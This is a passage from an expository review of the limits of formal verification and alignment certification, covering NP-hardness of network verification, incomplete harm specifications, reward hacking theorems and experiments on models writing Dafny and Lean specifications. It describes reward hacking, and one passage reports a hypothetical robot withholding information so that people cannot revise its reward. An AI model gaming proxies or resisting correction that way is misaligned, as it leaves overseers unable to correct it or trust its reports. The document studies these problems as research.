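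1 − max(0, 1 − s)

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results for the brackets. With a = 0, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 0, the total is 3 and the puzzle is solved. With a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 0, the third bracket fails and the total is 2.

Since inputs can also be fractions, the network needs a way to detect them. For each input it computes

max(0, ½ − a) + max(0, a − ½) − ½

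which is 0 only if a is 0 or 1. The corresponding part of the 2017 proof also let through values in between, such as ½. The forbidden output is a total of 3 with all these extra values at 0. Proving that the network never produces it amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution. A method that quickly verified every network would therefore quickly solve every 3SAT puzzle, and with it every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

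Simplifying the network doesn't necessarily help. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single layer of neurons between input and output. They also prove it for networks whose weights and constants take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that it is NP-hard even to approximate a network's largest output to within any constant factor.

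Limiting the number of neurons removes the obstacle. Each neuron is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its sum. Once a verifier fixes which neurons are on, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly check whether it can produce the forbidden output. There are about a million on/off patterns to try with 20 neurons, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ with 300.

NP-hardness describes the worst case as networks grow, and the proof uses networks built to encode puzzles. A particular trained network may be much easier to verify. For instance, a neuron that computes max(0, 3x − 1) is always on when x lies between 0.5 and 1, so a verifier working on that range can ignore the possibility that it is off. Engineers have verified properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance. But we can't assume that trained networks are always easy to verify. Sälzer and Lange observe that all known algorithms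 that always reach a correct verdict scale poorly to large networks.

Verification is also easier when a network has few inputs. According to Froese and colleagues, a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons has at most about n to the power h × d regions on which it is linear. With one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, the limit is about a million regions for two inputs and 10³⁰ for ten. Checking every region is feasible for a controller that reads two sensors, but not for a system that reads images or text. Froese and colleagues also show that no method can do much better in the worst case, assuming that 3SAT takes exponential time.

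Some restrictions on a network's design make useful properties easy to compute. For networks that represent only convex functions, whose graphs never bulge upwards, Froese and colleagues can compute in polynomial time a common measure of how sharply the output can change when the input changes slightly. But such a network could not, for example, give doses of a drug a score that rises to a peak at the best dose and then falls.

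Young (2025) reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that a simplified problem of interpreting instructions is NP-hard. Each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and the system must find a combination that satisfies all the constraints. Young infers that any system that makes such judgements quickly must use shortcuts that may miss some cases. This applies to long instructions in the worst case. An instruction with 20 ambiguous terms has only about a million readings, so a computer can try them all.

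### Two barriers to certifying alignment

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines these results with an argument about the limits of testing. Agarwal considers procedures that certify systems as aligned, meaning that they behave as a given mathematical definition requires. Such a verifier is:

- sound if it never certifies a misaligned system;
- complete if it certifies every aligned one;
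- tractable if its running time grows only polynomially with the system's size.

Agarwal argues that no verifier can have all three qualities, because of a semantic barrier and a statistical barrier.

The semantic barrier consists of Rice's theorem, which concerns undecidability, and the NP-hardness of network verification. The NP-hardness result assumes that the verifier must handle a broad class of ReLU networks, and the undecidability result assumes that it must handle transformers that can run any algorithm. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models can't strictly run any algorithm, because they have fixed limits on text length and numerical precision. Only NP-hardness applies to them. Agarwal extends NP-hardness to every non-trivial property, which is too broad. For example, outputting 0 for the input 0 is a non-trivial property, since some networks have it and others don't,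 but running a network once is enough to check it. The NP-hardness proofs concern properties that cover a whole range of inputs.

The statistical barrier assumes that alignment depends on all possible inputs. For any finite set of test inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned one will then behave identically on every test. Agarwal's example is a system that reads a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values. A verifier that tests only other inputs can't tell them apart, so to remain sound it must reject both, which makes it incomplete. More tests make the gaps smaller, but n tests always leave a gap of at least 1/(n + 1).

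This is a good argument against certification by testing alone. However, Agarwal defines a verifier as something that receives the system itself, and a verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if NP-hard verification problems had fast algorithms. That is wrong for verifiers that can read a network's weights, because Sälzer and Lange show that such an algorithm would solve their verification problem for ReLU networks even if the inputs could be any real numbers. Agarwal's overall conclusion still holds if P ≠ NP, because the semantic barrier is then enough to establish it.

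A method can still have any two of the three qualities. Programs such as Reluplex and Marabou are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Agarwal considers them practical for moderately sized components, such as embedded controllers. Testing is fast but not sound, though enough tests can limit the probability of certifying a misaligned system. Agarwal places all current alignment evaluations in this group. They measure substitutes for alignment, such as benchmark scores, so nobody can calculate how often they certify a misaligned system.

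A verifier can also be sound and fast if it is allowed to answer "inconclusive". Interval bound propagation, for example, computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value. It ignores how the neurons' values are related, so the bounds can be too wide. If two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the method allows anything from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x in half and treating each half separately would halve this error.

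Agarwal tried the method on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The property to verify was that the output is at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The method certified a box covering 49% of this region but was inconclusive for one covering 64%. This result mostly reflects how crude the method is, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the theorem. The 32 neurons divide the plane along at most 32 lines into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece, so an exact check of the whole region would be quick.

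Limiting the guarantee to a region of expected inputs makes verification more practical, but the problem remains NP-hard, since the 3SAT proof still holds when every input is restricted to values between 0 and 1. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens outside the region. Agarwal thinks ensuring that the region includes the inputs the system will receive is harder than the verification itself.

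### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

An argument much like Turing's also applies to an AI system that checks other programs. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, define three properties of such a system:

- it is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may output "don't know";
- a group of people trusts it if they all assume that it is accurate;
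- it has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. In the simplest version, A is a system that judges whether programs always stop, and A itself always finishes. Someone writes a program G that runs A on G's own text:

- if A outputs "always stops", G loops forever;
- otherwise, G stops.

If A output "always stops", G would loop forever and A's answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives that output, so G stops. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, but A cannot output the correct answer because doing so would make it false. A longer version of the proof covers systems that use randomness or may run forever.

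The human's proof uses trust in A as a premise. Someone who doesn't assume that A is accurate has shown only that G stops if A is accurate, and A could output that conditional statement too without contradicting itself. Panigrahy and Sharan let trust rest on proofs, tests or even a mistake, as long as people assume that A is accurate. If trust meant only 99% confidence in A, people would have good reason to believe that G stops, but not the unconditional proof that the definition of human-level reasoning requires. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems whose probabilities are roughly right, but there trust means assuming that they are.

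People can face the same obstacle, so the result doesn't show that humans have an insight that machines lack, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't aim to show this. For example, if a program stops unless Alice declares that it will stop, Alice can't correctly declare that it will, but Bob can. Similarly, a separate AI system could give the correct answer about G. Improving A doesn't remove the obstacle, because someone can build a new version of G around the improved system.

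The theorem does not rule out verified trust in an accurate AI system. For example, a system could output "always stops" only when it has found a proof and a reliable checker has accepted it. Its users would have to accept "don't know" for some programs, including the G built around it.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to every non-trivial property of behaviour, such as never entering a harmful state, as long as running A doesn't by itself determine whether a program has the property. The problem remains under a time limit. For any number of steps T, they construct a program that provably doesn't stop within T steps, but an accurate A must output "don't know" about it unless A itself runs for nearly T steps.

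The construction fails if A judges only programs that have too little time or memory to run A, because G must be able to run A. But A could then no longer check systems as powerful as itself, which may be the ones people most want to check. A less restrictive change is to weaken the definition of human-level reasoning so that A has to match humans only on problems that don't depend on A's own output. The proof doesn't rule out a system that is accurate, trusted and human-level in this sense, and its tasks would still include checking a sorting routine or the controller of a medical pump.

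## What the theorems on stating goals and harms rule out

The theorems on checking take the specification as given. Other results concern whether anyone can write a complete specification of harm, and what happens when a system pursues a goal that leaves out something people value.

### Young's argument about harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can specify harm completely, however many rules or examples they add. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer to a question is. If O is the true answer to "is this action harmful?" and a fraction p of actions are harmful, then

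H(O) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit if half of all actions are harmful, about 0.47 bits if a tenth are, and 0 if none are. Mutual information, I(O;I), is the part of that uncertainty that disappears for someone who knows I, the specification's verdict on the same action. The uncertainty that remains is the conditional entropy H(O | I), so

I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O | I)

Young's theorem is that I(O;I) < H(O) whenever the truth about harm, O, is external to the specification, I. Since I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O | I), this means that H(O | I) > 0, so the specification leaves some cases of harm undetermined. The proof sketch assumes that O, being external, contains information missing from I. This is the same as assuming that I doesn't determine O, so the theorem only restates its premise.

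If "external" means only that the truth doesn't depend on the specification, the theorem is false. Someone who tosses a coin and writes down the result has a complete record of an external event. Whether a list is in order doesn't depend on anyone's specification either, yet the sorting specification determines the answer for every list. Young compares a specification to a map, which cannot contain everything about the territory, but a map can still completely answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether a road connects two towns.

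Whether harm is like this depends on facts about harm, and Young offers some. Chemotherapy may harm one patient and help another. Some harms, such as bias in an algorithm, may come to light only years later. People also add new categories of harm, such as emotional harm, after engineers have written the rules. These are good reasons to expect gaps in any specification written today, but they don't prove that every possible specification must have them.

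Young also defines semantic entropy, which measures how much people differ over what a word means. Suppose hospital staff can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Minimizing total harm may favour the five, while minimizing the worst individual harm favours the one. If people are evenly split between these two meanings of "minimize harm", the semantic entropy is 1 bit. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment with a concept whose semantic entropy is above zero. The supporting argument infers a shortfall in mutual information from H(O) being above zero, and the coin toss is a counterexample to that step. The conjecture is still plausible in one sense, since no single rule can match two conflicting meanings. A hospital could adopt one of the two rules as a precise specification, but people would still disagree about what "minimize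 harm" means.

Formal definitions of harm exist. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes a counterfactual account, under which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. It also gives a formula for a causal account, which compares a decision with a baseline that turned out harmless. Applying either account to chemotherapy requires a causal model of the treatment and a choice of what counts as a good outcome. The causal formula also requires a choice of baseline. Given these inputs, the definition is precise, so any remaining dispute is about the inputs.

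Young proposes the ratio I(O;I)/H(O) as a measure of how well aligned a system is. This ratio can rank safety specifications in the wrong order. Suppose a tenth of all actions are harmful:

| Specification | Harmful actions it permits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids a fifth of all actions, including every harmful one | None | 0.57 |
| Forbids nine-tenths of the harmful actions and nothing else | A tenth of them | 0.83 |
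| Forbids every harmless action and permits every harmful one | All | 1 |

The worst specification gets a perfect score because mutual information measures how well someone could predict the truth from the verdict, even if the verdict is always wrong. The first specification has a low ratio because it also forbids harmless actions, but it is the only one that prevents all harm. In a later paper, Young repeats the claim that any specification of harm is incomplete and turns to physically enforced limits that don't depend on software.

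*The Alignment Trap* (2025) contains a similar argument. One of its theorems is that a truly safe policy requires more information than any feasible neural network can store for safety rules. The proof sketch assumes that safety consists of many independent, arbitrary and incompressible rules that exceed the network's capacity, and this assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Another theorem is about how rare safe behaviour is. There are 256 possible yes-or-no functions of three yes-or-no inputs, so if only one is safe, the safe fraction is 1/256. But if safety only requires answering "no" to one particular combination of inputs, half of the functions are safe. Rarity also doesn't prevent someone who isn't choosing at random from finding a safe function. Programmers routinely write correct sorting functions, which are a tiny fraction of all functions on lists.

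### A goal that leaves something out

An incomplete specification may still be good enough, depending on what it omits and how a system uses it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy goal that mentions only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

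Suppose a situation has two attributes, a and b, and its true value is ln a + ln b, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The attributes share ten units of a resource, so a + b = 10, and the proxy rewards only a.

| a | b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

A robot that starts at (1, 9) does good at first, so someone who watched only the early stages would conclude that the proxy works. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by only 1%, but the true value falls by 4.6.

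The outcome therefore depends on how strongly the robot optimizes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under broad conditions, that as optimization of a proxy gets stronger, the average true reward changes direction at most once. If it rises and then falls, the paper calls the turning point the hacking threshold. In this example the threshold is at a = 5, and a robot that stopped there would do no damage.

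Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle down, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could take a little more from it and raise the proxy further. They also prove that the true value eventually falls below any given level under two conditions:

- For every level u, the feasible situations worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or bad.
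- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Diminishing returns on every attribute, as in the example, satisfy the first condition if values and costs add up across attributes and no attribute becomes almost free. If the true value were a + b instead, every way of dividing the ten units would be worth 10, so the robot would do no harm. The second condition also matters, because if some law or physical limit kept b from falling below 1, the true value would never drop below 2.20 on the way from (5, 5), even though the robot's goal doesn't include b.

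Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. The total value eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two of the four the designers reward.

One remedy is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any rise in a suitably chosen proxy then raises true value by the same amount. If a is 2, b is 5 and three units of the resource are unused, the robot can raise a to 5 without changing b, and true value rises from 2.30 to 3.22. This is difficult because the robot would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

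Another remedy is to revise the goal repeatedly. The person checks the world at regular intervals and either changes the proxy or switches the robot off. If the robot might destroy a large amount of b for a tiny gain in a, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Revision works better with a robot that never wastes resources. At (2, 8), which is worth 2.77, an extra unit is worth more in a than in b, so the person rewards a. The robot moves to (4, 6), raising the value to 3.18. If the person waits too long and the robot moves on to (7, 3), the value drops to 3.04, and the person should reward b instead.

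Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeatedly revising the goal keeps increasing the true value until the attributes that matter most are equally worth improving. This requires the robot to change the world slowly relative to how often the person revises the goal, and not to prevent those revisions. The person must also recognize which attributes currently matter most. Revising the goal while also protecting the attributes it omits would eventually lead to the best possible situation, but each remedy is hard to put into practice.

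Researchers still propose revising goals. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists static evaluation as one cause of reward hacking and updating the reward during training as a remedy. But a proof applies to a particular specification, so each change to the specification may require a new proof.

### When raising one score can never lower another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to optimize by any method and to any degree. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. A reward function gives points for actions in particular situations, and a policy's value J is the average total it earns, usually with less weight on later points. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies X and Y such that

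J₁(X) > J₁(Y) and J₂(X) < J₂(Y)

Two reward functions are unhackable if changing the policy never raises the score on one while lowering it on the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. If it scores one choice of rooms above another, the gap is at least one point, and the kitchen's single point can at most make the two choices equal for the owner.

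This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose X cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, while Y cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. X scores higher on the proxy (0.6 to 0.5), but Y has the higher true value (1.5 to 0.6).

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this to any set of policies with "volume", meaning the set contains a region in which all the probabilities can vary slightly. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank the policies in the same order. Each reward function values a policy by a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two sets of weights point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one sum and lowers the other. For the cleaning robot, that change is spending slightly more time in the attic and much less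 in the kitchen.

The set of all policies has volume, and so does the set of policies that score within some margin of the best possible. Ignoring bad policies therefore doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem also covers robots that act almost predictably but sometimes try something at random, as many do during training.

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. To find one, they gradually change the true reward towards one that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. Just before a ranking reverses, the two policies tie, and a tie contradicts neither ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies must not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation. The original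 theorem fails for two policies, which always lie on a line, because a reward function that isn't constant must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it.

Even in a narrow domain, an engineer can choose a hackable proxy. A controller that reads one of ten sensor values, chooses one of three settings and always responds to the same value in the same way has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible policies. Because that number is finite, an unhackable proxy exists, barring special cases, but the engineer may not find it. Rewarding only the attic was a natural simplification, and it failed. General-purpose systems on digital computers also have finitely many possible settings, so finiteness alone doesn't separate them from narrow ones.

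The more the available policies vary, the harder it usually is to simplify the reward without reversing a ranking. Skalse and colleagues examine an environment with two situations and two actions, which has only four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings of these policies. In each of those 12, only one of the six pairs of policies can tie unless the reward becomes constant.

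Giving a system a narrow goal isn't enough either. If the reward for a narrow task is a proxy for everything people value, the theorem implies that the two are hackable on a rich set of policies. For example, a robot rewarded only for clean dishes may flood the kitchen. This is less of a problem for a lift controller that can only move the lift and open its doors, because its actions affect few of the things people value. A narrow domain avoids the problem to the extent that engineers restrict what the system can do.

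The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single reversed pair makes two functions hackable even if no training process would find it, so a hackable proxy may never cause trouble. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a weaker definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Suppose that in the earlier example b can't fall below 1. A robot that moves from (0.5, 9.5) to (9, 1) raises the true value from 1.56 to 2.20. The robot has improved on its starting point, though the proxy is still hackable in the strict sense because it ranks (9, 1) above (5, 5). *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a reward repaired through feedback is not hackable in the weaker sense, given the paper's assumptions.

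### The same problem in world models

A system with the right goal can also go wrong if it plans with a faulty world model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when the real ranking is the reverse. On any set of policies with volume, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or one of the two rankings rates all policies equally. For finite sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward don't guarantee an unexploitable model, so a small set of policies offers less protection against exploitable models than against hackable rewards.

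The paper obtains a positive result by ignoring small reversals. Let each step earn between 0 and 1 point, and let δ be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any next-step outcome. Reversals count only if the two policies differ by more than ε points both in the model and in reality. None can occur if the planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps that carry weight, is at most

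½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 10.6 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the limit to only about 100 steps. The formula is tight, so no better limit holds for all models with a given error.

This seriously restricts planning with a single predictive model. It matters less for the sound overapproximations that Ammann proposes, because they only have to include every real behaviour, not rank policies correctly.

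### Incomplete contracts

People already specify open-ended work in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts with reward functions. A complete contract would set the reward for every action in every state of the world. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 may look complete, but the parties don't intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

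Contracts are incomplete for several reasons, most of which have parallels in AI. People can't foresee every circumstance, and it takes effort to work out and draft more terms. Courts can't verify some facts, much as engineers can't train a system to pursue some goals. Sometimes the parties could write more but prefer to renegotiate once they know more, or to let a court fill the gap. Because several of these reasons concern effort or good judgement, the lack of complete contracts is weak evidence that they can't be written. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield nevertheless consider misspecified rewards largely unavoidable.

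A more precise reward can make matters worse. Economists have studied this problem in jobs that combine measurable and unmeasurable tasks. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving. If a garage pays mechanics for each completed repair, they may tell customers they need repairs they don't need. For a driverless car, it may be better to weaken the reward for speed, which is easy to measure, so that the car still cooperates with other drivers. This problem resembles the omitted-attribute model, with effort as the limited resource.

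Contracts work despite their gaps because they rely on laws and customs outside the text. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. If its reward depends only on moving boxes, it will knock the vase over. A person hired on the same terms would walk around it, knowing that breaking it could mean blame, a bill or dismissal.

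Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that writing all of a community's norms into an AI system would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. A robot carrying boxes might be right to knock over a vase in its path if the boxes held medical equipment that patients urgently needed, but not if those patients believed that breaking the vase would anger the gods. The researchers would instead build systems that predict, as people do, which actions a community would condemn. Even if engineers proved that a robot obeys these predictions, they would not have proved that the predictions are correct.

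Employees have interests of their own before they sign a contract, but *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that an AI agent has no inherent values, and that a conflict can arise because nobody can specify its objective completely and correctly. Once it has an objective, though, it may act strategically. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that expects people to rewrite its reward and withholds information to preserve the original one, which would defeat the remedy of repeatedly revising the reward.

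The comparison with contracts supports the claim that specifications for open-ended work will have gaps. Such specifications may still be useful, since much of the economy runs on incomplete contracts. The comparison also suggests that trust in general-purpose AI would have to rest partly on something other than proof, as trust in a contract rests partly on courts and custom.

### Scores and pass/fail specifications

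None of these results proves that open-ended tasks have no complete specification. The identity behind Young's theorem holds for every specification, but it doesn't show that any particular one is incomplete. The hackability theorem covers every pair of reward functions on a rich set of policies, however weakly anyone optimizes them, but it proves only that the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite order. In the omitted-attribute model, losses are unlimited only if a system pursues a fixed goal to the limit.

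Most specifications in formal verification are pass/fail conditions rather than scores to maximize. For example, a program either meets a sorting specification or doesn't. Used as a reward function, a pass/fail specification gives the same score to every policy that is certain to meet it. The reward is therefore constant among those policies, and a constant reward is unhackable with respect to any other reward.

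The danger returns if a system maximizes something else within the limits of its specification. Suppose engineers prove that the robot in the omitted-attribute example will never let b fall below 3. If it still maximizes a, it will stop at (7, 3), where the true value is 3.04, close to the best possible 3.22. But the engineers can set that limit only if they know that b matters. If people also value a third attribute that neither the goal nor the limit covers, the robot can drive that attribute to its minimum.

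## Experiments on AI systems that write formal specifications

Galois expects specification to remain an obstacle even if AI makes proofs easy to produce. In 2026, several groups tested this by having language models write specifications as well as programs and proofs. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examined how much assurance the label "verified" provides about a program that such a system produces.

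### Three checks on a verified program

Their experiments use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer states a postcondition in a line that begins with the word "ensures", and the verifier tries to prove that the program meets it. Vempaty and colleagues distinguish three checks:

1. Acceptance: the verifier accepts the program.
2. Binding: at least one of the program's postconditions refers to a condition defined in a separate specification.
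3. Fidelity: the specification expresses what the user wanted.

Their example is a routine that returns the largest number in a list. The specification defines a condition called MaxCorrect. For a non-empty list, it ought to require two things of the result m:

- m is in the list;
- x ≤ m for every x in the list.

If the program has no "ensures" line, the verifier still checks a few things, such as that the program finishes, but it has no postcondition to prove. The program can therefore return any number and still pass the acceptance check. It fails the binding check because nothing connects it to MaxCorrect, even if MaxCorrect is a perfect definition.

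Suppose the postcondition does refer to MaxCorrect, but MaxCorrect requires only that the result isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 passes both checks, although the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Testing the condition on sample answers can reveal the fault, because it should accept 7 and reject 0 but accepts both.

The binding check takes less than a hundredth of a second because it only searches the postconditions for names that the specification defines. It ignores what the names mean, so it can wrongly reject or accept a postcondition. For example, "result = 2x" is a complete and correct postcondition for a doubling routine, but the check rejects it because it uses no name from the specification. A condition that is always true passes if it contains one of those names. Vempaty and colleagues therefore caution that a missing reference doesn't show that a proof is empty.

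They applied the checks to a system that Li and colleagues described in 2025, in which a language model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It made ten attempts at each of the 164 short programming exercises in HumanEval, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 samples. Only 1.9% of the accepted samples passed the binding check, and 94.7% had no postcondition. On two other sets of exercises, 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted samples passed.

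These low figures probably reflect the prompt more than the model's ability. Vempaty and colleagues reused the example program from Li's prompt, which has no postcondition, and the model imitated it. Most of the programs worked, with 92.6% of all samples passing HumanEval's own tests. The experiment mainly shows that the 99.1% figure is misleading, because a user could take it to mean that almost every program had been proved correct.

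Vempaty and colleagues also tested a stricter system of their own. One AI agent writes the specification, another writes the program and a third directs the proof. The system doesn't count a component as verified unless it passes the binding check, and it delivers the finished program in Rust. The researchers ran hidden tests, which the model never sees, on every program whose components had all passed:

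| Task set | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| Part of VeriContest | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

When a verified program fails a test, the most obvious cause is a weak specification, but an error in the test, in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the code that connects the program to the test could also cause the failure. Vempaty and colleagues didn't sort the failures by cause. All their main results come from Claude Opus 4.7, so other models may do better or worse.

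### Inferring the rule and being given it

A more direct test of whether specification is the obstacle is to give a model the same problem twice, once with the intended rule and once without. Anthropic did this with logic bugs, which *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, so anyone looking for them has to work out what the program is supposed to do.

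The researchers chose 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026, nine of them in the database SQLite and the rest in three libraries for images and compression. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty source code. In the blind trials the model had to infer the rule that the code broke, and in the informed trials the researchers supplied it. The model got credit for a bug if it submitted an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* gives the results:

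| Method | Bugs found, rule inferred | Bugs found, rule given |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Code review | 11 | 20 |

An informal correctness proof is an argument that code obeys its rules, but no proof checker has verified it. Two methods that are more mechanical, generating many inputs and tracing the paths through a program, found nothing in the blind trials and little in the informed ones.

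Using informal proof, the model therefore found well under half of the bugs without the rule and all of them with it. This probably overstates the value of a specification, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that the code broke. A full specification of SQLite would contain many rules, most of which the code obeys, and the model would have to find the broken one among them.

The model may also have remembered some bugs from its training data. Anthropic asked nine models about the 21 bugs without showing them the code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed afterwards. Nine of the bugs were not recalled by any model. In blind code review, the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found five of those nine and ten of the other twelve.

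The twelve bugs may be easier to find than the nine, so memory need not explain that difference. Claude Opus 4.5, which recalled none of the bugs, found four of the twelve and one of the nine. Memory also poorly explains the rise from 8 to 21, because the same model took part in both kinds of trial, although a stated rule might have helped it remember. The blind scores are harder to trust, since a model that remembers a bug doesn't have to infer anything.

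Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, made a similar comparison with machine-checked proofs. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that users reported in real Python projects, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to repair the code. They repeated the formal parts of the experiment with three different verifiers, which accounts for the ranges below:

| What the model received besides the issue and the code | Repairs that passed the hidden tests |
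|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the repair | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

Writing its own specification gave the model no clear advantage. It could nearly always prove that its program met that specification, so the proofs weren't the obstacle. More likely, when the model misinterpreted an issue, the same error went into both the specification and the program, and the proof showed only that the two agreed.

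A correct specification raised the success rate by about ten points. Roughly three of those points came from learning where the repair belonged, and the rest came from learning what it should do. This information came from AI agents that had seen the official repair and the hidden tests before writing the correct specifications. Ma and colleagues rejected specifications that disclosed the repair's code, but a good specification necessarily answers questions that the issue leaves open.

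The structured English specification did at least as well on the hidden tests, so the formal language doesn't explain the gain there. Ma and colleagues still conclude that only formal specifications close the gap that tests leave. The English group's success rate fell by 17.8 points when an AI auditor searched for inputs on which the repairs behaved differently from the official ones. The formal groups lost only 0.9 points on average when their programs also had to pass formal verification. But the English and formal groups faced different checks, and only the formal groups could use a verifier while they worked. The comparison supports using a verifier together with a correct specification, but it doesn't isolate the effect of writing the specification formally.

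Given a formal specification, models now complete most small tasks. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced programs with proofs for 95.0% of 423 Lean specifications, using up to 50 model calls for each. The specifications come from the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, who had found some in the benchmark too weak, so a few of these successes may be vacuous.

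### Checking the specification itself

Ma and colleagues also had AI auditors judge the specifications that Claude wrote. On average, 56% passed, ranging from 46.0% to 61.4% across the three verifiers. Few failed because they excluded legitimate inputs or accepted faulty versions of the functions described. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of the specifications, was covering only part of what the issue required, which Ma and colleagues call a failure of faithfulness.

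In one example, the charting program Matplotlib cut off the tops of some histograms because it calculated the chart's limits from too few points. A specification for this calculation must require the rectangle around the chart to contain every point. That alone would permit an enormous rectangle, so each side must also touch a point. Together, these two conditions completely specify the function. But if a repair involves several functions and the specification describes only one, checking against it won't reveal errors in the others.

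In the audit, 92% of the specifications written for repairs that failed the hidden tests also failed, compared with 51% of those written for successful repairs. Good specifications may help the model repair code, or difficult issues may only make both tasks harder. In about half of its successful repairs, then, the model fixed the code without being able to state fully what the repair should achieve.

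For the benchmark's own specifications, Ma and colleagues used a longer series of checks:

- The official repair has to verify, and the original faulty code has to fail.
- Most versions of the repair with one small change, such as a different operator, have to fail as well.
- The version of the repair written for the verifier has to agree with the real code on at least 100,000 generated inputs.
- AI auditors search for wrong programs that the specification accepts and correct behaviour that it rejects.

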